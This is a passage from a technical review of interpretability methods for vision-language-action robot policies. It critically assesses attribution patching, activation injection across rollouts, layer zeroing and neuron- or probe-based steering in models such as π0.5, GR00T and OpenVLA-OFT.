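The reported p-values imply that the correlations use 98 points for GR00T and 63 for π0.5. Those counts would match seven kinds of change at each of 14 layers in GR00T and 9 in π0.5, if noun and verb replacements count separately. If the 63 points are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for π0.5's correlation runs from −0.16 to 0.33, which rules out close agreement.

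Reversed directions produced the worst errors in π0.5. At layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, the estimates ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0013, while the exact effects ranged from −0.05 to −0.35. The exact effects had the opposite sign and were at least 38 times larger in magnitude. Leaving out reversed directions raised the rank correlation only to 0.251.

π0.5's column in the table above therefore needs caution. Exact patching confirms that reversed directions have a large effect at several layers, and that early layers respond strongly to changes in the instruction. But the ranking of verbs above nouns and the full profile across layers come from estimates that failed their check. The study also used the estimates to choose which layers to patch exactly, so it may have missed layers that matter.

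The early-layer effects in π0.5 also seem to conflict with *Causal Analysis*, which found that the expert reads the target mainly from middle-to-late layers. The two results are compatible if the early layers affect the velocity without determining which object the arm reaches for. Measuring E after exact patches at layers 0 to 5 would test this.

Wulff and Cangelosi attribute the underestimates to nonlinearities that accumulate between the patched layer and the output. This would make the estimates least accurate in early layers, which fits their overall comparison. But for changes other than reversed directions, they report reasonable agreement in the early layers and growing underestimates in later ones. Saturated attention or the squared loss could also contribute. Repeating the comparison with a linear measure would separate the effect of the loss from that of the network.

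### A large effect with little change in representation

In GR00T N1.7, reversing the direction in an instruction had some of the largest estimated effects but barely changed CKA, which measures how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs. An empty instruction changed CKA the most. Wulff and Cangelosi propose that "left" and "right" have similar vectors because they are the same type of word and appear in similar contexts. A small difference between the vectors could still have a large effect if the action expert is sensitive to that direction in activation space.

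This is plausible, because CKA treats all directions alike while the effect on the action depends on the gradient. Changing an activation by 0.1 along a direction where the output's slope is 20 changes the output by about 2, while changing it by 5 along a direction where the slope is 0.01 changes the output by only 0.05.

CKA can also miss a large change because it subtracts the average first. If three activations change from −1, 0 and 1 to 4, 5 and 6, their CKA is still 1, even though each rose by 5. Reporting the average length of δ and its component along the gradient would show whether reversed directions cause a small change or a large one that CKA does not detect.

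π0.5 showed no clear dissociation of this kind. Its CKA changed visibly only for empty instructions and reversed directions.

### What the loss leaves open

The study shows that altering the instruction changes the expert's predictions, and exact patching identifies some of the layers where the change has an effect. Because the loss compares every prediction with the original demonstration, it can't show that either policy understood the instruction. A policy that understood a reversed instruction should have a lower loss against a demonstration of the new task than against the original demonstration. The experiments included no rollouts, so they don't show whether any of these layers affects task success.

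The comparison also cannot show that GR00T's separate cross-attention causes its periodic pattern or makes its estimates more reliable, because the two policies also differ in their backbones, training and number of expert layers. A direct test would be to train two versions of one policy that differ only in how the expert reads the backbone.

### When to screen, and how many sites to recheck

Exact patching is the better choice for whole layers, because π0.5 needs only 18 patched passes per pair and GR00T N1.7 needs 32. Kramár and colleagues also suggest exact patching for full layers. Attribution patching is worth considering for hundreds of smaller sites, such as individual heads or token positions, but only after a pilot has compared it with exact patching on the same policy, type of input change, denoising steps and outcome measure.

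The pilot should include sites with small estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, allowed 256 exact measurements per layer in language models. They spread a pilot across eight groups of components, ranked by estimate size, and spent the remaining measurements on the largest estimates. Pilots of 32 or 64 measurements worked better than pilots of 16, and 128 brought no consistent gain. Adding the pilot's median error to the unmeasured estimates reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. Calculating this correction from the top-ranked sites alone increased the error in eight of nine settings.

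For a grid of 900 sites, a reasonable rule is to patch 64 exactly as a pilot, eight from each of eight groups. The researcher can use the estimates for screening if their rank correlation with the exact effects is at least 0.8 and no site in the lower half of the estimates has an effect large enough to matter. The researcher then patches the 192 remaining sites with the largest estimates, which brings the total to 256 exact patches, or 28 per cent of the grid. If the pilot fails, as it would have for π0.5, the researcher can either patch all 900 sites or patch larger groups of them. The 0.8 threshold is a judgement, and the numbers of patches come from language models, so a study of a new VLA may need more.

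Passing the pilot doesn't rule out missed sites. Even if none of the 32 sites tested from the lower half matters, up to about 9 per cent of that half (around 40 of 450 sites) could still matter at 95 per cent confidence. Kramár and colleagues address this by patching random subsets of the unchecked sites and comparing the average outcome with and without each site. This gives an upper limit on the largest effect the screen could have missed. If that limit is too high for the intended claim, the researcher should patch more of the remaining sites exactly.

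## Replacing activations throughout a rollout

Patching a single action chunk shows where the arm starts to go, but not whether the donor's signal would guide it through a whole grasp. Activation injection repeats the patch every time the policy runs. Once the arm has moved, however, the recipient's cameras no longer show the scene for which the policy computed the donor's activations, a mismatch that a single patch at the first timestep avoids.

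### Recording one episode and injecting it into another

The procedure for a flow-matching policy is as follows.

1. Run the donor episode and keep it only if it succeeds. Save the chosen layers' activations at every call to the policy and every denoising step, together with the starting noise.
2. Start the recipient episode with its own scene and instruction.
3. At the recipient's first call, overwrite the chosen layers with the activations from the donor's first call, using the donor's noise. Let the rest of the computation proceed.
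4. Execute the resulting actions, take new camera images, and repeat with the donor's second call, third call and so on.
5. Compare the result with unedited runs of both tasks.

The recordings are large. Suppose a 300-step episode calls the policy 30 times, with ten denoising steps per call. Saving two layers of π0.5's action expert, each with 50 positions of 1,024 numbers, produces 30 × 10 × 2 × 50 × 1,024 ≈ 31 million numbers, or about 61 megabytes at two bytes per number. Grant and colleagues stored 4.3 terabytes of activations.

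The two episodes rarely have the same length. If the donor's recording ends first, the researcher can stop injecting and let the policy continue on its own, as Grant and colleagues did with their physical arm. The episodes can also fall out of phase, so that the recipient receives activations from the donor's grasp while its own hand is still approaching the object. Dynamic time warping can match the steps by the hand's path instead of by step number. Instructions of different lengths don't cause alignment problems in the expert, because the injection covers only the action positions.

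Grant and colleagues use three main settings:

- Null injection takes activations from a run with the correct instruction and puts them into a run of the same task with an empty one.
- Same-scene injection uses two tasks that share a scene but have different target objects.
- Cross-task injection uses tasks with different scenes.

Their project page also lists cross-seed injection, which transfers activations between runs of the same task with different starting conditions. This is a useful control because a failure can't be due to a change of task.

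Task success means something different for null injection and cross-task injection. Null injection can restore the task, but in a cross-task run the donor's objects may be missing, so the arm can follow the donor perfectly without completing any task. An earlier abstract by Grant and colleagues, for ICLR 2026, reported no successful cross-task transfers in more than 528 pairs. Their later analysis of the arm's movement showed that in π0.5 the injected activations had steered it towards the donor's targets.

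### Recovering episodes with an empty instruction

The current version of Grant and colleagues' paper covers six models and more than 420,000 rollouts, and several of its results differ from those in the March 2026 version. In the March version, OpenVLA-OFT still completed the recipient's task in about half of its cross-task episodes, compared with 5.0 per cent in the current one. The ICLR abstract also claimed that π0.5 performs as well with an empty prompt as with a correct one, but the low success rate on LIBERO's goal suite now contradicts this.

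In the March version, π0.5's actions under an empty prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.775 to its normal actions. Injecting the backbone's activations from a correctly instructed run raised this to 0.999, and task success recovered to 73–77 per cent. Injecting only layer 0's activations gave a cosine similarity of 0.997. Grant and colleagues took the recovery as evidence that the visual pathway dominates.

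Injecting activations from a donor run that received the correct instruction doesn't isolate the effect of visual information. If the injection covers every backbone position, it restores the text activations along with the image activations. In π0.5, even the image positions can hold information from the instruction. A donor run with the correct images and an empty prompt would supply only visual information.

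Injecting at layer 0 alone gives nearly the same result as injecting at all layers because the later backbone layers repeat the donor's computation when every position at layer 0 has the donor's values. The match therefore doesn't show that the first layer has already identified the task.

With null injection, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 33 of 234 episodes on the goal suite, 43 of 294 on the object suite and 31 of 216 on the spatial suite, or 14 to 15 per cent on each. With an empty prompt and no injection, it succeeded in 96 per cent of object episodes and 58 per cent of spatial ones. The injection therefore removed most of the model's success on those two suites and must have damaged the policy, although Grant and colleagues call the result minimal recovery. The paper describes the injected values as "zero-baseline activations", and the March version lists almost the same rates under zeroing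 a layer. These figures are weak evidence about how OpenVLA-OFT uses language until it is clear which operation produced them.

### Steering one task with the activations of another

In Grant and colleagues' cross-task experiments, the override rate, excluding near-ties, was 99.8 per cent for X-VLA, 99.6 per cent for π0.5, 96.4 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT, 57.0 per cent for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1 per cent for SmolVLA.

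Counting near-ties barely changes π0.5's rate, because it has so few, but it lowers OpenVLA-OFT's to 77.9 per cent and X-VLA's to about 40 or 53 per cent, depending on the measure. π0.5 therefore shows the clearest transfer, while X-VLA's near-perfect headline rate covers only the minority of its cases that are not near-ties.

The rates for GR00T N1.5 and SmolVLA are hard to distinguish from general disruption, since random vectors score about 50 per cent. GR00T's rate also varies widely between suites. In the March version, which has the same average, it is 85.6 per cent on the goal suite, 52.2 on the object suite and 33.3 on the long tasks. Only the goal result is clearly above what disruption would produce. In a separate analysis of SmolVLA on MetaWorld, behaviour was donor-like in only 12.4 per cent of cases, and the policy mostly continued with the recipient's task.

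Success on the recipient's task is less informative, as one π0.5 result shows. On the goal suite, success fell from 91.5 per cent to 0.4 per cent with backbone injection and to 1.3 per cent with injection at expert layer 16, over 236 episodes per condition. But the injected episodes also used another task's instruction, which alone reduced success to zero, so the fall can't be attributed to the injection. A spatial-suite experiment kept the recipient's own instruction, and backbone injection still reduced success from 34 of 34 episodes to 7 of 34 (95 per cent interval, 10 to 37 per cent).

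Interpreting same-scene results also requires knowing which task was scored. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 87.8 per cent of these episodes on the goal suite and 71.8 per cent on the long tasks. The injection usually redirected the arm if these rates measure success on the donor's task, but usually did not if they measure success on the recipient's.

### Different failures from the backbone and the expert

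In π0.5, injecting expert activations from the wrong task made the arm move purposefully to the wrong place, while injecting backbone activations from the wrong task tended to make it stall until the time limit. Grant and colleagues infer that the backbone encodes the goal and the expert encodes the movement. They suggest using this distinction to diagnose failures. A purposeful reach to the wrong place would suggest a problem in the expert, and the lack of a committed movement would suggest one in the backbone.

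The behaviours do differ, but that doesn't establish the diagnosis. A backbone that identifies the wrong object can also produce a confident reach to the wrong place, as happens when a single noun patch changes the target. Stalling could result from a mismatch between the injected backbone activations and the expert's own input. Validating the rule would require applying it to natural failures with known causes.

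The March version also tested whether goals and movements occupy separate directions within the expert. At layer 17, Grant and colleagues identified the 20 activation dimensions, out of 1,024, that best distinguished four tasks, and injected only those. The recipient's task still succeeded in every episode for three task pairs and in 67 per cent of episodes for a fourth. Injecting all 1,024 dimensions reduced success to zero for four of the five pairs. Injecting 15 dimensions associated with movement gave the same pattern as the 20 goal dimensions.

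They conclude that goals and movements are separable. However, neither small injection redirected the arm, so the experiment doesn't show that either set of dimensions controls anything. Replacing 2 per cent of an activation may be too small a change to redirect the arm. Injecting 20 random dimensions would test this, and so would enlarging each set until one changed the target.

### Trials on a UR10e arm

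Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a physical Universal Robots UR10e arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 teleoperated episodes covering seven tabletop tasks. Without intervention, the fine-tuned model succeeded in 160 of 210 trials (76 per cent). They recorded activations at expert layers 16 and 17 and injected them at every call, using the donor's noise and the recipient's instruction.

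For one pair of tasks, the injection was run in both directions. The robot performed the donor's task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction (95 per cent Wilson interval 87 to 100 per cent) and 18 of 26 in the other (50 to 83 per cent). In the weaker direction, the arm always reached first for the donor's target, but it sometimes failed to grasp a soft toy and then diverged.

The redirection did not occur in either control, an uninjected run in a matched scene or an injection of a random direction with the same magnitude at the same layers. The intervals for the real injections don't overlap with those of either control, so a disturbance of that size is not enough by itself to send the arm to the donor's target. All the trials come from one pair, so the result may not hold for other tasks.

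Grant and colleagues then moved the donor's object by 10 to 15 cm before injecting the donor's activations. In all 50 trials, 25 in each direction, the arm went to the recorded position instead of the object and closed its gripper on empty air. The confidence interval for this rate is 93 to 100 per cent overall and 87 to 100 per cent for each direction. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong colour order. A displacement of about a centimetre was enough to make the grasp fail.

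Grant and colleagues conclude that the injected activations contain a movement tied to workspace coordinates. In the March version, they claim more broadly that imitation learning binds the policies' movements to absolute positions instead of to objects. The displacement trials support the narrower claim, but they also include evidence against the broader one, because the same policy reached for the moved object when it was given the donor's instruction without injection.

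### When the injection copies a finished action

π0.5's expert has 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17, so the injection overwrites the last two. After layer 17, only a final normalisation and a linear map remain before the predicted velocity. Overwriting layer 17 at all 50 action positions and every denoising step therefore fixes the velocities. With the donor's noise, the policy must return the donor's action chunk, whatever the cameras show.

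The injection at layer 16 adds nothing in this case, because the injection at layer 17 replaces everything layer 16 contributed. The arm misses the moved object because no information about its new position can reach the motors. Sending the donor's recorded motor commands straight to the arm would produce the same result. This replay is the most important missing baseline for the 50 displacement trials. If it matches the injection, those trials show only that the injection reproduces recorded commands.

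Partial injection might seem to avoid the problem. On the goal suite, Grant and colleagues blended the donor's activations into layers 16 and 17,

h = (1 − α)·h_live + α·h_donor,

and ran 35 episodes at each dose α. They interpret the gradual change as a bias that grows with the dose, and not a switch that works only at full strength.

Mixing two finished actions could produce much the same curve. The blend happens twice, at layers 16 and 17. If layer 17 roughly preserves the proportions it receives, the donor's share of its output after the second blend is 1 − (1 − α)². At α = 0.5, that share rises from 50 per cent after the first blend to 75 per cent after the second.

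| α | Donor's estimated share | Donor-like episodes | Successes on recipient's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| 0.25 | 44% | 4 of 35 | 19 of 35 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 34 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| 0.75 | 94% | 35 of 35 | 5 of 35 |
| 1 | 100% | 35 of 35 | 4 of 35 |

For two actions of equal size, the mixture becomes closer to the donor action when the donor's share passes 50 per cent, at α = 0.29. The observed change falls between α = 0.25 and α = 0.5, consistent with this estimate. The estimate ignores the network's nonlinearities and the changing camera images, so it doesn't prove that mixing explains the curve, but it does show that the curve can be explained without a stored motor program. The 35 episodes at each dose come from only seven task pairs.

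The average cosine similarity with the donor's actions peaks at 0.71 at half dose and falls to 0.55 at full dose. Unmatched noise in these simulated runs may cause the drop, because the live computation can correct part of the mismatch at half dose but none of it at full dose.

Another control changed the order of the donor's steps, with 54 episodes per condition. The override rate was 100 per cent when the steps were injected in their original order, 94.4 per cent when they were matched by the hand's path, and 87.0 per cent (interval 76 to 94) when they were shuffled. A shuffled recording can't guide the arm through a normal approach, grasp and release, so the override rate mainly reflects the overall direction of movement and can't establish that the arm replayed an ordered sequence.

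Grant and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 episodes to see whether too little data causes the policy to bind to coordinates. Injection overrode all 54 episodes at every data size, compared with 1 of 54 without injection. But copying the final layer should override any policy, no matter how well it has learned to track objects. A better test would compare how the three policies respond without injection when an object moves.

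### Earlier injection sites

Injecting activations at an earlier site leaves more computation before the motor output, but this helps only if some of that computation can still respond to the current scene. In a single-stream model, overwriting every token position at layer 0 replaces the camera images and the instruction with the donor's, so the remaining layers compute the donor's action. The arm would then miss an object that had moved, as it would with final-layer injection, which replays the donor's recorded outputs.

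Grant and colleagues' experiments on OpenVLA-OFT also cover earlier layers. For each of 45 task pairs per suite, they ran six episodes, five with activations injected at a single layer (0, 8, 16, 24 or the last) and one with activations injected at all layers. The table gives the results pooled over all six episode types, with near-ties excluded from the override rate.

| Suite | Override rate | 95% interval | Success on recipient's task |
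|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 100.0% | 98.3–100.0% | 0.0% |
| Object | 97.0% | 93.7–98.6% | 19.7% |
| Spatial | 90.8% | 86.4–93.9% | 0.4% |
| Long | 97.7% | 94.7–99.0% | 0.0% |

Donor-like movement is therefore not limited to the last layer. On the goal suite, every episode with a clear classification followed the donor, including those with injection at layer 0. This doesn't show what the early activations encode, because supplying the donor's inputs would have the same effect. The layers also can't be compared, because the results are pooled across them. On the object suite, about a fifth of episodes still completed the recipient's task, and separate results for each layer would show whether these came mainly from the early sites.

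In a model with a separate expert, a more informative experiment would inject only the action positions at an early expert layer, such as layer 3 of π0.5. Later expert layers could still access the current images through the backbone. If the arm went to the object's recorded position anyway, the early activations would be able to determine the target location even when the current images conflict with it. If the arm went to the object's new position, the later layers would be using the current images to guide it. The donor's noise and robot state would need to match the recipient's, and the test should include a replay of the recorded motor commands.

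### Object identity or stored coordinates

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* found that patching the noun's position in an early backbone layer redirects the arm to where the named object is in the recipient's scene, even if the donor's object was elsewhere. In the displacement trials, the arm instead went to the donor's coordinates. These results can both be true because the interventions leave different parts of the computation free to respond to the current images.

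Suppose the banana is on the left in the donor's scene and on the right in the recipient's. The table shows where the arm should go when the donor's activations replace the recipient's at different sites.

| Injected or patched site | What can still respond to the recipient's pictures | Expected reach |
|---|---|---|
| Noun, early backbone layer | The image positions and all later layers | Right |
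| Text after the noun, at the layers the expert reads | Part of the expert's input, but the text already specifies a location | Left |
| Every backbone position | Nothing, unless the expert receives other information about the scene | Left |
| Every action position, last expert layer | Nothing | Left |

A policy can therefore identify and search for objects normally, yet still go to fixed coordinates when someone injects activations at the last stage of its computation.

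The noun patches, however, act on only one chunk at the first timestep, so they don't show that the arm would go on to grasp the banana. Repeating the noun patch throughout a rollout, with the object moved 10 cm, would test whether it does, and whether the location comes from the current picture or from a small set of positions learned in training.

Evidence about how policies normally behave has to come from uninjected runs. Grant and colleagues changed the object's name in π0.5's instruction and found no significant difference in the hand's final position on any of three LIBERO suites (p = 0.247 for objects, 0.973 for goals and 0.067 for spatial relations). They conclude that the policy needs a name to start the task but that the name doesn't determine where the hand goes. Final position is a poor measure of whether the name matters, because the hand could pick up different objects and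 finish above the same plate. The spatial test has only 60 episodes, yet the name accounts for 17 per cent of the variation in final position. The conclusion also conflicts with Fang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 sometimes touches a newly requested object even when the original one is present.

Failures in particular layouts give some support to the idea that policies depend on learned positions. On one long LIBERO task, π0.5, X-VLA and SmolVLA all failed on every one of the same 25 consecutive seeds. X-VLA succeeded on 24 of 25 seeds in a neighbouring range, and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 23 of the 25 seeds where the others failed. So the task was possible from those starting states, and the weakness depended on the policy.

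In these failures, the arm may have gone to an old position, misjudged the new one or merely failed to grasp. Recording the hand's position when the gripper closes would distinguish these cases. If the object is moved 10 cm and the recorded position shifts 10 cm with it, the policy is tracking the object. No shift would mean that the policy is relying on a stored position, and a 4 cm shift would mean that it tracks the object only partly. In the UR10e's uninjected runs, π0.5 reached for a moved object, but after an injected recording ended, it also repeated fragments of its training tasks at their original coordinates. It may therefore track objects in familiar situations and fall back on learned positions in unfamiliar ones.

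### Zeroing a layer

Layer zeroing replaces a layer's activations with zeros throughout a rollout. Grant and colleagues found that zeroing any one of X-VLA's 24 layers reduced success to zero on all four LIBERO suites. The same happened with each of the 16 layers in GR00T N1.5's action expert and with each of the five OpenVLA-OFT layers they tested. SmolVLA was less sensitive. It still succeeded in 60 to 83 per cent of episodes on the goal and object suites when a single expert layer was zeroed. On the long tasks, it succeeded in 0 to 33 per cent, compared with 41.2 per cent when no layer was zeroed.

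Zeroing the residual stream does not show that every layer of X-VLA performs an essential step, because the stream at layer 12, for example, contains the input and the sum of everything the earlier layers have added. Suppose one of its entries is 10 before the layer, and the layer adds 0.5. Removing the layer's own contribution only changes the entry back to 10, but setting the stream to zero also erases the 10. If this happens at every position in a single-stream model, the later layers receive no information about the pictures or the instruction, so the model will almost certainly fail even if the zeroed layer did nothing useful.

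After its own stream is erased, a flow-matching expert still receives information from the backbone, but it no longer has information about the noise it is supposed to remove. Suppose an action component should be 0.6 and starts from noise of −0.4. The correct velocity is 1.0, but without information about the noise, the expert can at best use the average noise, 0, and predict 0.6. The component then ends at −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2. Such an error could ruin a grasp even if the expert still had the object's exact position. GR00T's failures therefore aren't good evidence that each expert layer contains part of a motor program.

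The comparison between models is also uncertain. OpenVLA-OFT's zeroing runs used an empty prompt, which alone reduces its success on the goal suite to 12 per cent. SmolVLA's tolerance of zeroing would be surprising if the intervention had erased the expert's whole stream, so the hook may have removed something different in that model. Reporting the size of the activation before and after the edit would settle this.

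To test what one layer contributes, a researcher should remove only what that layer adds to the residual stream, or replace it with its average over many inputs. The average removes the part that varies with the scene or instruction while keeping the later layers' input closer to normal. Replacing the contribution with one from a counterfactual run is a more specific test, because the arm can then fail by going to the object from that run. Zeroing the contribution doesn't direct the arm to another object, so a failure doesn't show what information the policy lost.

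## Steering along neurons and linear directions

Activation patching needs a donor run that shows the wanted behaviour. If a robot lifts a full cup too high and nobody has recorded a lower lift, there are no activations to copy. Steering instead moves the policy's activations along a chosen direction, such as one that corresponds to lift height.

### Choosing the edit

The basic edit adds a vector to an activation h,

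h′ = h + α·d/‖d‖,

where d is the direction and α the strength, which can be positive or negative.

The simplest direction is the average activation over fast episodes minus the average over slow ones. Other options are the weights of a linear probe, the output vector of a single neuron, and the gradient of the action with respect to the activation. A difference of averages exists even when the two groups hardly differ, so researchers should check that the direction separates them. As with probes, this check is too easy to pass in thousands of dimensions. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) therefore reduces the activations to three dimensions first. It studies world action models, which predict future images as well as actions. Normal and disturbed inputs separated well in two models and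 poorly in a third, and steering worked better in the first two. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the check needs little computation.

The right steering strength depends on the layer, because residual stream activations usually get longer with depth. Adding a vector of length 5 changes an activation of length 50 by 10 per cent, but one of length 500 by only 1 per cent. Expressing strength as a share of the activation's length makes layers easier to compare. Adding a vector to all 516 image and instruction positions is also a much larger intervention than adding it to the noun alone.

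The last choice is whether to apply an edit at every call to the policy or only during one phase, such as while the robot carries a mug. An edit that favours gripping the handle comes too late if the gripper has already closed on the rim.

### Checks for a steering result

Suppose an edit along a direction slows the hand from 10 to 8 cm/s. The direction may control speed, or the edit may have damaged the policy so that the arm hesitates. Reversing the edit's sign helps distinguish these explanations. If the opposite edit raises the speed to 12 cm/s, the direction probably controls speed, but if it also gives 8 cm/s, damage is more likely. Testing several strengths shows whether the effect grows steadily before the policy breaks down.

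Steering with random directions of the same length, at the same places and times, shows how much effect any disturbance of that size would have. With 19 random directions, the minimum for significance at the 5 per cent level, the real direction must have a larger effect than all of them. This control is lenient, because in 2,048 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given direction and may barely affect any direction the policy uses. The difference between two activations from normal runs, scaled to the same length, is a stricter control.

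Researchers should report task success at every steering strength, and any unintended changes to the robot's path, grip or episode length. They should also test the direction on new tasks and layouts, because a direction fitted in one scene may depend on where the objects were.

Steering also has simpler alternatives. To slow an arm, one can add "slowly" to the prompt or multiply each commanded displacement by 0.8. If the policy outputs absolute joint positions, the factor applies to the change from the current position. Rescaling requires no access to activations, and its immediate effect is known. Steering is more useful for behaviour that can't be produced by applying a simple formula to the output, such as holding a mug by its handle.

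### Neurons labelled with words

Häon and colleagues published the first steering method for VLAs based on their internal representations. It uses the multilayer perceptron in each transformer layer, whose output is a weighted sum,

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …,

where mᵢ is the activation of neuron i, which depends on the input, and vᵢ is its value vector, which is fixed after training. The method has three steps.

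1. Multiply each value vector by the unembedding matrix to score every token, and list the highest-scoring ones.
2. Group neurons whose top tokens share a meaning, such as "slow" or "up", by hand or with a clustering algorithm.
3. While the policy runs, clamp the activations of one group to a fixed number α.

Clamping a neuron's activation mᵢ to α adds (α − mᵢ)vᵢ to the output. With α = 10, this adds 8vᵢ if the activation was 2 but subtracts 2vᵢ if it was 12. A random control therefore has to match the size of the change, which using the same α doesn't guarantee.

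In simulation, Häon and colleagues steered groups of 10 or 20 neurons in OpenVLA, at six strengths from 2 to 20. They ran each configuration ten times on each of LIBERO's ten long tasks. Hand displacement was on average 27.7 per cent larger with the "fast" group than with the "slow" group. The "slow" group could produce this gap just by stalling the arm, so the result doesn't show that the "fast" neurons speed it up.

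The paper reports p < 0.001 for all ten matched comparisons, but the effect sizes range from −0.09 to 1.42. If these are standardised paired differences, an effect of −0.09 would need about 1,300 pairs to reach p < 0.001. The test therefore probably treated timesteps from the same rollout as independent samples.

In another test, they clamped "up" neurons in different parts of the network. The average displacement was 0.098 with neurons from all layers, 0.086 with the later half of the layers and 0.007 with the earlier half. They measured displacement along the Y axis, but LIBERO's vertical axis is normally Z, so if they used the usual axes, the test measured sideways movement.

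The physical experiments used π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that generates discrete action tokens, on a UR5 arm. Häon and colleagues fine-tuned it on 75 episodes of carrying a toy penguin at a low, medium or high height, which the prompt didn't mention. They then clamped six neurons at a time to an activation of 10 and ran ten rollouts per condition. Clamping the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, while clamping the "high" neurons produced paths about as high as those with no intervention. Clamping six random neurons also had little effect, and adding "low" or "high" to the prompt had less effect than steering.

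A second policy, fine-tuned on 120 episodes of carrying a toy seal at three speeds, gave a similar result. Steering the "slow" neurons reduced the predicted displacement, but steering the "fast" neurons hardly changed it. The test was open-loop: the robot executed only the unsteered actions, while the steered versions made predictions from the same observations. It therefore can't show whether a steered robot would have delivered the seal.

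### How well a word label predicts movement

A neuron's label describes which words its value vector promotes when fed directly into the output. If the neuron is in an early or middle layer, later layers transform that vector before it reaches the output. OpenVLA moves the arm only through action tokens, so a higher score for the word "up" has no direct effect on the movement. Any effect must come from how later layers transform the vector or from action tokens that the vector also promotes. For example, one of the "up" neurons has an action token among its five highest-scoring tokens.

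Some neurons in the UR5 groups also promote tokens that don't match their group's label. Three of the six "slow" neurons mainly promote forms of "safe", and two of the six "fast" neurons promote "risk". One "low" neuron has "high" as its second-ranked token. Häon and colleagues acknowledge that a group can mix different behaviours, such as moving slowly and getting stuck, and that a label's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

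On the UR5, only the "low" and "slow" interventions changed the movement in the direction of their labels. Häon and colleagues suggest that the baseline may already count as high and fast. A general weakening of movement would also explain the result. The random group's result is evidence against this, but the experiments used the same single random group throughout.

Later comparisons are mixed. When Buurmeijer and colleagues applied value vectors to π0.5, the policy kept its lift below an upper limit in about 74 per cent of rollouts but never reached a minimum height. Value vectors meant to make the arm grasp a wine bottle by its base reduced such grasps from 28 to 3 per cent. But when the arm had to choose between two bowls, they increased how often it chose the intended one from 48 to 94 per cent.

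Labels are therefore reasonable for shortlisting neurons, but they aren't enough to predict which way the arm will move. A direct test would be to clamp 100 "up" neurons one at a time, measure the arm's vertical displacement, and compare it with the displacement from clamping 100 unlabelled neurons in the same layers.

### The smallest edit that reaches a target reading

Buurmeijer and colleagues choose a direction from measured behaviour instead of words. They fit a linear probe, which they call an observer, to a quantity such as lift height or the object that the robot will choose. The probe outputs w·x + b, where x is the activation averaged over all backbone positions. They then look for the shortest vector u that moves this output to a target c.

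The edit has to satisfy w·(x + u) + b = c. If g = c − (w·x + b) is the gap between the target and the current reading, this becomes w·u = g. Any part of u perpendicular to w makes the edit longer without changing the reading, so the shortest edit is a multiple of w. Setting u = kw gives k‖w‖² = g, and therefore

u = g·w/‖w‖².

With w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (1, 1), the reading is 7. For a target of 12, the gap is 5 and ‖w‖² is 25, so u = (5/25)·(3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8). The new activation is (1.6, 1.8), whose reading is 3 × 1.6 + 4 × 1.8 = 12. Adding (5/3, 0) would also give 12, but that edit has length 1.67, while u has length 1.

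In practice the target is an interval. If the acceptable readings run from 12 to 15, the controller raises 7 to 12, lowers 16 to 15 and leaves 13 unchanged. A fixed edit that added 5 to every reading would turn an acceptable 13 into 18. The controller adds u to every backbone position, which is the smallest total change that moves the average by u. This guarantees only that the reading falls within the interval, and experiments must test whether the robot's behaviour changes accordingly.

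In π0 and π0-FAST, steering more strongly along probe directions generally produced larger changes in the six continuous action components. The gripper responded less regularly. The next table shows the percentage of closed-loop π0.5 rollouts with the intended behaviour. The first row comes from simulation and the others from a real arm.

| Intended behaviour | Rollouts per method | Unsteered | Changed prompt | Value vectors | Smallest edit |
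|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp wine bottle by its base | 100 | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
| Grasp coffee mug by its handle | 50 | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Choose banana, not metal fork | 50 | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Choose glass bowl, not plastic | 50 | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

The effects are large. For the mug, the 95 per cent Wilson interval is 60 to 84 per cent with the smallest edit and 33 to 60 per cent with a changed prompt. With every method, the robot still grasped the mug and, in the last two tasks, picked up whichever object it chose. The edit increased computation time by about 1 per cent.

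Buurmeijer and colleagues steered a policy to lift objects by either less than 10 cm or more than 20 cm. The steered policy met these limits much more often than the unsteered one and kept task success high. Changing the prompt made little difference, and sampling up to 100 action chunks and choosing the best one satisfied each limit in fewer than 10 per cent of rollouts. However, steering was unnecessary for this task because clipping the commanded motion also worked well, although the minimum height needed a 4 cm safety margin.

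The hardware probes were fitted to the 50 unsteered rollouts of each task. In the mug task, the policy grasped the handle in only seven of these (14 per cent). The method thus made an existing but uncommon behaviour frequent. A policy that never grasped the handle would provide no positive examples for the probe.

The experiments don't show whether these edits transfer to new tasks or objects, and they don't compare the edits with random ones of equal size. If the banana and fork kept their places, an edit that only sent the arm to one side could also reach 100 per cent. Swapping the two objects after fitting the probe would test this.

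This method uses the probe both to estimate how far the policy is from the target and to provide the direction of the edit. *ObserverBench* (2026), a test of such estimates, points out that a probe can do one well and the other badly. A researcher can test the two uses separately by replacing the direction while keeping the estimate, then replacing the estimate with a constant while keeping the direction.

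### Adjusting the strength from feedback

A strong edit may help while the arm carries an object but ruin the grasp a moment later. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) describe a task of putting a mug in a microwave, where a fixed edit lifted the mug so high that it hit the top of the opening. Their method, CTRL-STEER, clamps ten neurons as Häon and colleagues do, but updates the strength of the edit at each timestep from the measured height or speed.

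One version uses a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard feedback rule in engineering. If e is the target minus the current value, the strength is

α = 4e + 0.5·(sum of errors) + 1·(change in e),

limited to between 0 and 20. The height target is twice the starting height. For a hand that starts at 0.5 m and is now at 0.6 m, e is 0.4. If the errors so far sum to 8 and the previous error was 0.42, α is 1.6 + 4 − 0.02 = 5.58.

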